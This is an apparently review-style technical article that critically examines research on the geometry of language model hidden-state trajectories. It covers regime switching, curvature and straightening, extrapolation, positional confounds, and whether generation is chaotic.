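Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) made one of the missing comparisons in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They fitted switching models to four pairs of language models, each a base model and a version of it trained further for reasoning. Instead of PCA, they used a small network that learns to place neighbouring sentences of a solution close together.

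A model that switches between a few regimes predicted the next state better than a single linear model, but it did worse than the linear model when the sentences were shuffled. The improvement therefore depends on the order of the reasoning and not just on where the states lie. The fitting procedure infers the regimes from the whole trajectory, but this alone can't explain the improvement if the shuffled data were fitted in the same way.

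Another of their tests is less informative. They kept the fitted equations but randomly reassigned the regimes to steps, and prediction became much worse. This would happen even if the regimes had no meaning, because the fitting procedure had originally assigned each step to an equation that fitted it well.

The number of regimes varied across the eight language models and was not always four. Averaged over benchmarks, the effective number, which gives rarely used regimes less weight, ranged from 2.6 to 5.8. Training for reasoning raised it substantially in two model pairs and hardly at all in the others. The training did not always make regimes more persistent, despite the paper's title. The chance of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama-8B but barely changed in Qwen-14B, going from 0.78 to 0.77.

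To find out what the regimes represent, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence in solutions to GSM8K problems with a stage of reasoning. In all three language models they examined, different regimes were more common in different stages. The original four regimes had no such independent check. But the stages tend to come in a fixed order, from restating the problem to giving the answer, so regimes that depended only on position in the text would also match them. Comparing sentences from different stages at the same position would distinguish the two explanations.

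## Do reasoning trajectories follow topic, logic or correctness?

If the supposed manifold is semantic, its geometry should correspond to the meaning of the text. For a piece of reasoning, the geometry could reflect the topic, the logical form of the argument, or whether the conclusion is correct. Researchers have looked for all three in the positions of hidden states, the steps between them, and the bends in the path they form.

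### Position, velocity and curvature

Suppose a model reads an argument, and we record one vector *y*<sub>*t*</sub> for each sentence. This vector is the position. The velocity is the difference between successive positions, *v*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *y*<sub>*t*</sub>. Menger curvature uses three consecutive positions and equals 1/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the circle that passes through them:

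$$\kappa_t = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{2\sin\theta}{\lVert y_{t+1}-y_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here *θ* is the angle between the two velocities. For the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the velocities are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which meet at a right angle. The first and third points are 5 apart, so the curvature is 2/5 = 0.4 and the circle has a radius of 2.5.

If we add (100, 100) to all three points, the positions change but the velocities and the curvature stay the same. Velocity therefore removes anything constant throughout a text. If we rotate the whole path, the velocities change direction but the curvature stays the same.

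### The same argument on different subjects

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, used these quantities to separate logic from subject matter. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One argument begins with "A implies B", which becomes "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop" in the weather version. The finance version is about a firm's ability to pay interest. The collection has 2,430 texts, of which 2,400 are rewrites and the other 30 may be the abstract originals.

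They ran the texts through six models from the Qwen and Llama families and took final-layer hidden states. They then compared pairs of texts step by step, using the average cosine similarity for positions and velocities and the correlation between the two sequences of curvatures. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The scores for Qwen3 0.6B are typical:

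| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Velocity, sentences shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, sentences shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that topic and language dominate position, while logic governs velocity. The position scores support only the claim about language. Texts on the same topic are barely more alike in position than texts with the same logic (0.30 versus 0.26), and roughly a quarter of the pairs in each group also share a language, which alone could account for about 0.2 of either score.

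"Governs" is also a strong word for a velocity score of 0.17. If each velocity is the sum of a part shared by all texts with the same logic and a part specific to the text, a similarity score of 0.17 means that the shared part makes up about 17% of the squared length. The curvature result is stronger and holds across models, with scores for shared logic between 0.46 and 0.58.

### Logic or wording?

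A much simpler account predicts the same pattern. Suppose the vector for each sentence is the sum of a large language vector, a topic vector, a vector for the type of sentence (a conditional, a plain fact or a conclusion) and some noise. Positions would cluster by language. Velocity is the difference between one position and the next, so the language and topic vectors cancel and the change in sentence type remains. Two versions of the same argument have the same type of sentence at every step, so their velocities agree. This account does not require a manifold, a continuous path or any representation of whether a conclusion follows.

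The data set makes sentence types easy to recognise. In the English weather text, the rules have the form "If …, then …", and the conclusions begin with phrases such as "From [1] and [5]". The German version has "Wenn …, dann …" and "Aus [1] und [5] folgt". The bracketed numbers are the same in every language.

Curvature could also reflect sentence type. The formula divides by the distance between the positions before and after a sentence, so curvature is larger when they are close together. Three conditionals in a row will therefore tend to have higher curvature than two conditionals followed by a fact, and these runs occur in the same places in every version of an argument.

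Zhou and colleagues argue that the shuffled texts show that logical order matters. But if each text gets its own random order, the sentence types no longer line up either, so the simpler account would also explain the collapse. A better control would apply the same random order to all versions of an argument, so that the sentence types still line up but some conclusions come before their premises. If the similarity remained, it would come from the wording.

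Another option is to vary the wording while keeping the logic. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) expresses one form of argument in 14 sentence templates. Some put the condition first, some put it last, and some use "whenever" instead of "if". The paper also varies the word that introduces the conclusion and sets aside three templates for testing. Trajectories that stayed similar across such templates would be much better evidence that logic matters.

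Zhou and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that language models recombine surface patterns without understanding them. The findings can't settle that dispute, because surface patterns could produce them too. Similarity between languages is somewhat harder to explain by surface patterns, because "if" and the German "wenn" are different words. A model that represents them alike has learned something more abstract than spelling, but it may have learned grammar rather than valid inference.

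### What averaging does to a path

Zhou and colleagues describe their vectors in two ways. Their theory uses a vector for the whole text so far, while their account of the experiment averages the hidden states of the tokens in the current step only. The choice matters for claims about smoothness. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the vector for sentence *t* and *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average of all the sentences so far, with sentences of equal length, then

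$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - m_{t-1}}{t}$$

The steps of a running average shrink as the text grows, whatever the sentences contain. For example, if the sentence vectors alternate between 0 and 12, the running averages are 0, 6, 4, 6, 4.8 and 6. By the sixth sentence, a jump of 12 moves the average by only 1.2. A running average would therefore look smooth even for unrelated sentences.

However, averaging is unlikely to explain the effect of logic. It shrinks the steps, which makes the curvature rise towards the end of any text, so texts with different arguments should also correlate. Those correlations are only about 0.1, so shared wording is the more serious concern.

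The theory also assumes that the recorded states are samples from a smooth curve. Zhou and colleagues construct such a curve by fading in each token gradually, but this also works for shuffled or meaningless text. Their proof covers only stretches where no token is entering the sequence. When a token enters, even as a vector of zeros, attention covers an additional position and the output can jump. As evidence of smoothness, they plot the step lengths in six answers to one maths problem and find no abrupt jumps. They acknowledge that no measurement on discrete text can verify smoothness.

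### Does scale simplify the path?

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) studied reasoning written by models themselves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered questions in four domains, always choosing the most probable token and writing at most 512 tokens per answer. This gave more than 25,000 trajectories of final-layer states, with one state per token.

The paper's global dimension is the number of principal components that hold 95% of the variance. Its alignment score measures how closely each trajectory's overall displacement, from the last prompt token to the last generated token, matches the average direction. Its coherence score is the average cosine similarity between successive velocities.

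| Domain | Questions | Global dimension, 8B → 70B | Change in alignment | Coherence, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | +0.22 | −0.40 → −0.40 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | +0.15 | −0.40 → −0.40 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | +0.18 | −0.42 → −0.40 |
| Maths | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | −0.01 | −0.42 → −0.40 |

Anderson describes the change on legal questions as "crystallisation", in which the larger model reasons along a simpler and more standard path. But the global dimension is measured from the state at the last prompt token, before the model has written any reasoning, so it describes how the model represents a collection of questions. It also depends on the size of the collection. Code has only 164 questions, and 164 points can't span more than 163 directions, so it was bound to look compact.

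The repeated value of 501 is suspicious. A program that computes only 500 components, counts those that fall short of 95% and adds one will return 501 whenever 500 components aren't enough. If that happened here, both models exceeded the limit, and the repeated value isn't evidence that the dimension for maths stayed constant.

A second result appears to have the same problem. Anderson divides the global dimension by the typical dimension of a single trajectory and reports that, for law, this ratio fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, which the paper interprets as the "untangling" of a manifold. The ratio of 9.82 equals 501/51, which suggests a second limit at 50 components. The larger model's global dimension is 274, so a ratio of 0.98 puts its single trajectories at about 280 dimensions. On these figures, most of the tenfold fall comes from the rise in single-trajectory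 dimension from 51 to 280, which a changed limit could explain. Elsewhere, the paper gives the smaller model's ratio as about 1.1, in which case the ratio hardly changed.

Alignment may partly reflect formatting. All prompts end with the same marker that opens the model's turn, and a finished answer ends with a standard stop marker. The displacement between these two markers would be similar for any subject. An answer cut off at 512 tokens ends on an arbitrary word, so a model that finishes more of its answers would have a higher alignment score even if its reasoning were the same. Comparing only finished answers, and measuring up to the token before the stop marker, would remove this effect.

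The coherence of −0.4 is the most consistent result, and random variation between states can explain it. If the states were independent draws from one cloud, each would appear in two successive velocities with opposite signs, and the average similarity would be about −0.5. For the noisy process described earlier, in which each state is *r* times the last one plus fresh noise, the value is −(1−*r*)/2. A coherence of −0.4 then corresponds to *r* = 0.2, so successive states are only weakly related. Anderson instead interprets the coherence as a universal zigzag, perhaps caused by attention and feed-forward layers working against each other.

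The interpretation of −0.4 depends on the null comparison. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025), which studies trajectories across layers, compares each one with a path that has the same step lengths but random directions. Such steps have an average similarity of zero, so −0.4 would look like a strong tendency to reverse. Compared with independent positions, −0.4 is evidence of a slight tendency to persist. Under either comparison, the trajectory does not flow smoothly from token to token.

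Anderson also trained a network to predict the last state of a legal answer from the first state and the first velocity. A small decoder then recovered the answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. The model may have partly settled on an answer before it reasons, and decoding the answer directly from the first state would test this. Either way, the result depends on early states carrying information about the answer, not on the shape they form.

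### Trajectories with fewer than ten dimensions

*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* covers more models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families. The models answered general-knowledge questions in up to 15,000 tokens. The researchers used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate the dimension of the states along each answer separately. The estimates fell with depth, often to below ten.

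Anderson estimated the dimension at about 15 to 25 in all conditions. This doesn't conflict with the lower estimate, because Anderson's points come from different questions rather than a single text. Even a random walk can look two-dimensional, as explained earlier, so a low estimate along a single text doesn't establish a manifold.

The controls in the paper don't rule out this explanation. In one, the researchers shuffled the order of the states within each trajectory and recomputed the dimension. This can't change the dimension, because each state keeps the same neighbours. A real control would have required shuffling the tokens and running the model again. The researchers also tried loosely structured prompts and shortened trajectories. They report that none of the controls reproduced the stable, compact manifolds, but give no figures.

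The two papers do disagree about what compression means. Anderson treats the lower dimension for law as a possible sign of expertise, whereas *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* finds that models with lower-dimensional trajectories don't consistently perform better. It therefore adds a measure of how far the states spread out, called information volume:

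$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\left(1 + d\,\sigma_i^2\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the hidden state and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>² is the variance along principal component *i*. The paper combines this with two dimensions in a "reasoning health" score:

$$H = \ln(D_{\text{world}})\,\frac{V}{e^{0.1\,D_{\text{stim}}}}$$

*D*<sub>world</sub> is the estimated dimension of the model's token embeddings, and *D*<sub>stim</sub> is the dimension of its trajectories. The score doesn't use correct answers, but it ranked models in nearly the same order as published benchmarks, with rank correlations above 0.9.

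However, the score may largely measure model size. Larger models usually have longer hidden state vectors, which increase every term in *V*. If *dσ*<sub>*i*</sub>² is large, doubling *d* adds about 0.35 to that term, or 350 over a thousand components. *D*<sub>world</sub> is close to the length of the vectors, so it also grows with model size. Longer answers tend to increase *V* too, because a text of *T* tokens can have at most *T* − 1 components with any variance. Larger models generally do better on benchmarks, so the score would correlate highly with benchmark results even if the geometry had nothing to do with reasoning. The paper compares the full score with parts of itself, but comparing it with parameter count and answer length is more important.

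### Telling correct answers from incorrect ones

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of correctness in the trajectory across layers. They gave a model a question with one candidate answer attached and recorded how each layer changed the hidden state at each token. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model yields about 1,600 of these updates. An LSTM, a small network that reads vectors one at a time and keeps a running summary, learned to predict from the updates whether the answer was correct.

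The LSTM was compared with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the components of a middle-layer hidden state. Such a probe may learn which words tend to appear in correct answers on one benchmark, and then fail on another. To test this, each method was trained on one benchmark at a time, from a set of eight covering common sense, science and reading comprehension, and evaluated on others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM had the higher average on unfamiliar benchmarks for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

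Individual results differ widely from the averages. Some of the LSTM's losses were large, although Damirchi and colleagues describe them as marginal. After training on SocialIQA, it scored 56% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 72% for the probe. It also did strangely well on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, scoring 97% after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 85% after training on BoolQ itself. Without that result, its average lead for ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

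Further experiments tested which features of the trajectory mattered. The figures are average accuracies on unfamiliar benchmarks:

| Trained on | Linear probe | Updates, order ignored | Updates in order | Hidden states in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 73.2% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 72.8% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 69.9% |

Damirchi and colleagues argue that updates transfer better because they leave out fixed information about words. The table doesn't consistently support this, since the same LSTM did better with hidden states for two of the three training sets. An LSTM could also, in principle, rebuild most of the hidden state from the updates, because a token's updates up to any layer add up to the hidden state at that layer minus the vector it started from.

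Order seems to help. A network that averaged its outputs over all the updates, regardless of order, achieved 30% to 65% of the LSTM's improvement over the probe. But the order also indicates which layer an update came from, and an update may mean something different in layer 5 than in layer 25. Giving the order-free network the layer and token position of each update would test whether the path itself adds anything.

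Simple measures of the path were much less useful. Damirchi and colleagues tried the length of the updates, changes in that length, and two kinds of curvature. Length worked best, but none consistently matched the model's own accuracy across benchmarks. If correct answers followed smoother paths, curvature should have separated them from incorrect ones. The LSTM's success requires only that the updates for right and wrong answers differ in some learnable way, which could be true whether or not the states lie on a manifold.

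Results on toxic language were also mixed. When trained on one collection and tested on another with subtler examples, the LSTM scored 84% with Llama's updates and 82% with Llama's hidden states, while the probe scored 80%. With Qwen2.5-14B, the hidden states did slightly better than the updates.

### Correctness in reasoning that the model writes

Damirchi and colleagues scored answers they supplied, so their results don't show that one can spot an error while a model is reasoning. Other studies have looked at text that models generate. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that the states from each step of a solution occupy a separate region, even in models without special training for reasoning. It also reports that the late steps help predict whether the final answer will be correct.

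Studies link success to different features of the path. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found larger changes in hidden states when a reasoning model was correct, mainly on subjects that require reasoning. The difference was much weaker in a model not trained for reasoning. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) compared the directions of successive changes over several turns of a task. The median similarity was negative in most cases and more strongly negative in failed attempts, but it was 0.127 in successful coding attempts.

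Both kinds of measurement can depend on the length of the text. A random walk's distance from its start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a 100-step walk is about ten times as long as the straight line between its ends, and a 400-step walk about twenty times as long. The longer walk therefore looks half as direct, although both follow the same rule. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) that length strongly affected their measurements on programming, maths and logic problems. After they corrected for length, the clearest difference was in programming, where reasoning-trained models followed more direct paths on harder problems than comparable models without that training.

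If a model answers easy questions correctly and hard ones incorrectly, a classifier meant to predict correctness from hidden states may learn to recognise hard questions instead. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) avoids this by generating several solutions to the same question and comparing successful with unsuccessful ones at the same relative stage. Any remaining difference can't come from the question, though it may still come from the words the model has written so far.

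## Are trajectories smooth, stable or chaotic?

Extending the last few steps of a smooth path predicts its next point. A stable path recovers from small disturbances, while a chaotic one magnifies them. Researchers have looked for all three properties in the trajectory across tokens, mostly by measuring the angles between steps or running a model twice from slightly different starting points.

### Measuring straightness with an angle

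The idea that prediction straightens trajectories comes from vision research. Successive frames of a video are hard to extrapolate pixel by pixel, and a 2019 study proposed that the visual system turns them into a straighter internal path. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in brain scans of people listening to speech.

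Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, applied the idea to text. They subtracted each hidden state from the next to get the steps *v*, then measured the angle between successive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

For states at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The angle is 0 degrees for a straight path and 180 degrees for a complete reversal. Unlike Menger curvature, it stays the same if the whole path becomes ten times larger.

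In GPT-2 XL, the average angle over 8,408 sentences fell from the first layer to the middle layers, then stayed level for some sentences and rose again for others. In an untrained copy, the angle did not change systematically across layers. The fall was larger in bigger GPT-2 models. It was also larger in models trained on 100 million words than in models trained on 1 million, but training on a billion words did not increase it further.

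"Straighter" is relative here, because the angles in their plots lie roughly between 100 and 130 degrees. Some simple paths in a space of many dimensions provide a comparison:

| Path | Typical angle |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° |
| Random walk | 90° |
| Noisy states with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours | 104° |
| Noisy states with a correlation of 0.3 | 110° |
| Unrelated states | 120° |

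The 120-degree angle for unrelated states corresponds to a similarity of −0.5 between successive steps, which is close to Anderson's coherence scores. A fall from 120 to 110 degrees therefore means that successive states have become somewhat more alike. The path still turns back more than it goes forward, so extending its last step would predict the next state poorly.

Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge a similar alternative. Predicting text may benefit from information that changes slowly, such as the topic, which would make the states change more slowly without any extrapolation.

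Hosseini and Fedorenko describe another experiment as perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis. They gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and extended each with the seven tokens that were most probable under the model. From about layer 7 onwards, the model's continuations had smaller angles than the human ones. But choosing the most probable tokens also makes the continuations more predictable, and they found separately that predictable sentences have slightly smaller angles, so the experiment may only repeat that correlation.

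### Straight paths and easy predictions

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) compared how sharply the path bends just before each token with the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper bends went with higher entropy. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so bending alone accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

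They also tested whether changing the angle changes the prediction. In a middle layer, they pushed one token's hidden state by a fifth of the distance to the next state, and tried 300 pushes per token. They found no reliable link between angle and entropy when they pushed in random directions or along the directions in which states vary most. When they pushed within the plane of the last two steps, larger angles reliably raised the entropy.

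This is better evidence than the correlation because the text stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the model extrapolates. Within that plane, a push that straightens the path adds some of the two latest states to the current one and subtracts some of the state before them. The model may be more confident simply because its state now contains more information about the most recent tokens.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how straightness changes as a model learns a pattern from its context. They placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and took a random walk between neighbouring squares, writing down the word at each stop. After reading a long walk, Gemma-2-27B gave higher scores to words on neighbouring squares than to other words. In the middle layers, its path over a new five-word walk was also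 about three-quarters of a standard deviation straighter than after a short context.

A harder version gave each square four possible words, so the model had to infer which words shared a square. The path straightened even for pairs of words that had never appeared next to each other in the context, so the model had evidently learned more about the grid than a list of word pairs.

However, extrapolation can't predict a random walk. From a square in the middle of the grid, the walk is equally likely to go straight, turn left, turn right or go back, so the average angle between successive steps is 90 degrees. If the model's states came to match the layout of the grid, their average angle would fall from about 120 degrees towards 90. The path would become straighter, but its next direction would be as unpredictable as before.

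The link with prediction also disappeared in tasks made of separate questions and answers. When the context contained examples of countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example. The path through the answers did not, even though Hosseini and colleagues analysed only cases that the model got right. In a riddle task, eight examples made the path through the answer less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different tasks, and that only some of these straighten the path.

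According to *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), the path straightens briefly at the last word of a sentence, and surprise and step length peak immediately afterwards. A straight stretch can therefore come just before a word that is hard to predict.

### Extrapolating the next state

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs Beyond Surprisal*, tried extrapolation directly. The method fits a straight line to the hidden states of the last three words and extends it by one step. This is equivalent to

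$$\hat h_t = \frac{4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3}}{3}$$

If the last three states were 1, 2 and 4 on a number line, the prediction would be about 5.33. The distance between the predicted and actual states is the extrapolation error.

To find out how far ahead the line is useful, Barenholtz compared its direction with the steps that followed. The score is the absolute cosine similarity, so a step straight ahead and a step straight back both score 1. These are the results for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers:

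| Layer | Step to the current word | 1 word later | 2 words later | 3 words later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Barenholtz compares these scores with 0.029, the average for random vectors, and concludes that layer 6 preserves its direction for one word. But the line and the step to the current word are not independent, because both depend on *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. The line points along *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*−3</sub>, and the step is *h*<sub>*t*</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. If all the states were unrelated, the cosine similarity between the line and the step would be about −0.5, giving a score of 0.5, which is close to the measured 0.44.

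Fitting a line to five words gives the same impression. Unrelated states would score 0.45, and the measured score was 0.39. The path at layer 6 is therefore probably turning back, and one could check this by keeping the sign of the similarity. For unrelated states, the line's mean squared error would be two-thirds larger than the error from predicting no change.

The steady 0.54 at layer 12 also has more than one explanation. If the states vary much more along one axis than along any other, most steps will lie near that axis. Moving back and forth along it would produce a high score at every distance, even if the trajectory had no momentum.

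Barenholtz mainly asked whether the extrapolation error helps predict how long people take to read each word. The largest data set contains 845,479 reading times from 181 people, who read ten stories one word at a time. The standard predictor of reading time is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context. Surprisal was almost uncorrelated with the extrapolation error (*r* = 0.044).

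Words high only in surprisal took about 4% longer to read than words low on both measures, and words high only in extrapolation error took about 0.8% longer. Adding extrapolation error to a statistical model that already included surprisal improved its AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, by just 2.5 points. With two Pythia models and 100 of the readers, the improvements were 67 and 13 points.

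Barenholtz also used 24 "garden-path" sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers towards the wrong grammatical structure. The extrapolation error improved the AIC by 10.7 points for these sentences, whereas surprisal from GPT-2 small didn't improve it. The extrapolation error contributed less when the analysis allowed some sentences to be harder than others for unrelated reasons.

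Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The formula gives the previous word's state a weight of 4/3, compared with 1 for the current word. If the states were unrelated, the previous word would contribute 53% of the squared error. Readers often slow down on the word after a difficult one, and the analysis controls for the previous reading time but not for the previous word's surprisal or frequency. Barenholtz's measure may therefore partly reflect the previous word's difficulty.

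### Position alone can trace a smooth curve

A model has to keep track of word order, so its hidden states contain information about each token's position. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated this information from the rest. They ran thousands of texts through a model and split each hidden state into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

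Here *μ* is the average of all the states, pos<sub>*t*</sub> is the average departure from it at position *t*, ctx<sub>*c*</sub> is the average departure in text *c*, and resid<sub>*c*,*t*</sub> is what remains. The position vectors traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, spanning roughly ten dimensions. The curve was still there when the model BLOOM received random tokens. A plot of hidden states can therefore show a smooth, low-dimensional trajectory even when the text is meaningless.

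The size of this effect depends on the model. Song and Zhong divided the strength of the strongest direction in the position vectors by the strength of the strongest direction in the states as a whole. The ratio was about 0.8 in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside attention.

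Token position distorts some measurements much more than others. If it accounted for half the variance and everything else were unrelated from token to token, neighbouring states would have a correlation of about 0.5, and steps would be about 29% shorter in the original order than after shuffling. Such a text would pass Zhang and colleagues' continuity test even if its words were random. Angles between neighbouring steps are less affected, because the positional part of the state changes very little from one token to the next. If that part traced a circle over 1,000 tokens, it would move by only 0.6% of the circle's radius per token.

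Shuffling recorded states can't rule out token position as the cause of straightening, because it scrambles the positions too. Ruling it out requires shuffling the words and running the model again, which keeps the positions the same. When Hosseini and colleagues did this for natural text, the straightening diminished, so position doesn't explain that result. Their grid experiment is less conclusive, because the short-context tests came within the first 64 tokens and the long-context tests came near the end of sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. Running the model on a shuffled walk of the same length would help show whether position explains the difference.

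Hosseini and Fedorenko compared human and generated continuations at identical positions, which also rules out position as a confound. Their comparison with an untrained model doesn't rule it out, because Song and Zhong found that models learn the smooth position curve during training. Zhou and colleagues found similarity between arguments with the same logic. Position can't explain this similarity, because shuffling the arguments removed nearly all of it while leaving positions about the same.

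King et al. and Barenholtz each repeated their measurements in Pythia models, which use rotation to encode position. This makes position a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because Llama 2 also uses rotation and still has a small position curve. A more thorough check would subtract pos<sub>*t*</sub> from every state and repeat the analysis.

### What happens to a small disturbance

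*Chaos in reason* tests stability by comparing two runs of a model at the same positions, so the position curve largely cancels out. It uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, and always picks the most probable token. The prompts asked for long answers on subjects such as interstellar propulsion. Before each run, the researchers added a random disturbance with a total length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings.

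The size of the disturbance had to fall within a narrow range, because a larger one would have changed the first generated token and a smaller one would have been lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The paper puts the rounding error in the activations at about 0.0005, as large as the disturbances themselves, although the early layers enlarge a disturbance. Some of the differences between runs could therefore come from rounding.

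The researchers first followed a disturbance across the layers. It grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle ones, where its size was proportional to its initial size, and shrank in the last ones. Attention and the feed-forward networks could enlarge disturbances in nearly every layer, while normalisation counteracted the growth. A second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, gave similar results in these tests, but the results across tokens come only from the DeepSeek model.

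Across tokens, about 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

The distance between two runs doesn't show the steady exponential growth that a Lyapunov exponent describes. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the distance before it levelled off, but the fits were generally poor. They conclude that they can't estimate the largest exponent robustly, and instead count how many tokens two runs generate before they first differ.

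### Why the Lyapunov exponent is hard to define

Suppose the two most probable tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.99. A disturbance that changes the difference by 0.005 has no effect on the text, but one that lowers the first score by 0.02 relative to the second switches the token, and the model then continues from a different text. How far the two runs eventually diverge depends on how those texts continue, so it is a poor measure of the size of the original disturbance.

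The structure of a transformer also prevents the gap between two runs from growing steadily before they pick different tokens. In a typical chaotic system, the whole state feeds back into the next one, so a gap can widen at every step. In a transformer, a hidden state depends on states in the layer below, and each new token enters with an undisturbed embedding. While both runs pick the same tokens, a disturbance can grow only as it passes up through the layers, and this model has 28 layers however long the text becomes. If the states stay bounded, the gap can't keep growing exponentially with the number of tokens, so the strict Lyapunov exponent across tokens can't be positive.

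An experiment that let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens supports this account. With very small windows, the runs differed almost immediately. With medium windows, they never differed, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window and left only identical generated tokens. With large windows, the prompt stayed visible and the runs eventually differed. The disturbance can have this effect without growing, by staying in the prompt until the model reaches a near-tie between two tokens.

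The time before the first different token could distinguish this process from ordinary chaos. Mabrok found that the share of positions with a near-tie between tokens is proportional to the largest gap that counts as a near-tie. If a disturbance does not grow, shrinking it tenfold should therefore make the near-ties it can flip ten times rarer and the wait about ten times longer. If it grows exponentially at a rate *λ*, shrinking it tenfold adds only (ln 10)/*λ* tokens to the wait, which is 46 tokens for *λ* = 0.05. The available range of disturbances is too narrow to tell these cases apart, but more precise arithmetic would widen it.

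Once the tokens differ, the hidden states differ partly because the model is processing different words. It is more interesting to ask whether the texts converge again after one run writes "begin" and the other "start". Comparing them position by position could miss this convergence if one text has an extra word. *Chaos in reason* therefore also uses distances that align the two paths first, and some of these grow gradually instead of jumping. But the paper computes them over sliding windows, which can make a sudden jump look gradual.

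The evidence shows that tiny disturbances can lead to different texts, but this alone doesn't make generation chaotic. A chaotic system stays sensitive to disturbances along its whole path. A ball resting on a ridge between two valleys is extremely sensitive to a push, but it settles once it rolls into a valley.

Lyapunov exponents are easier to interpret in systems that don't select a token at each step. *Chaos in reason* cites a 2025 paper by Tomihari and Karakida in which normalisation kept the largest exponents close to zero. It also cites Tanaka and Yamaguti, who reported positive exponents and chaotic attractors in CycleGAN, an image-generating network. An image can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so small differences between images can grow smoothly, unlike differences between token sequences.

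### Recurrence and dimension

A recurrence plot is a grid with a dot wherever the states at two times are close together. A regular cycle produces long diagonal lines because the path repeats itself. Random noise produces isolated dots. Chaotic systems often produce short diagonals because the path follows an earlier stretch for a while and then leaves it.

To make the plots comparable, the researchers adjusted the distance threshold so that dots filled a fixed share of the grid, such as 3%. Plots of the model's first layer looked much like noise. Plots of the last layer had many short diagonals and blocks, which formed when the states stayed in one region before moving to another. The paper compares this pattern with that of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

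Language can produce the same features without chaos. A repeated phrase creates a short diagonal, and a paragraph on one subject creates a block. The researchers traced some grid-like patterns to numbered lists and repeated templates. A useful comparison would be to feed the model human-written text of similar length. If the same diagonals appeared, they would reflect the structure of the text rather than the dynamics of generation.

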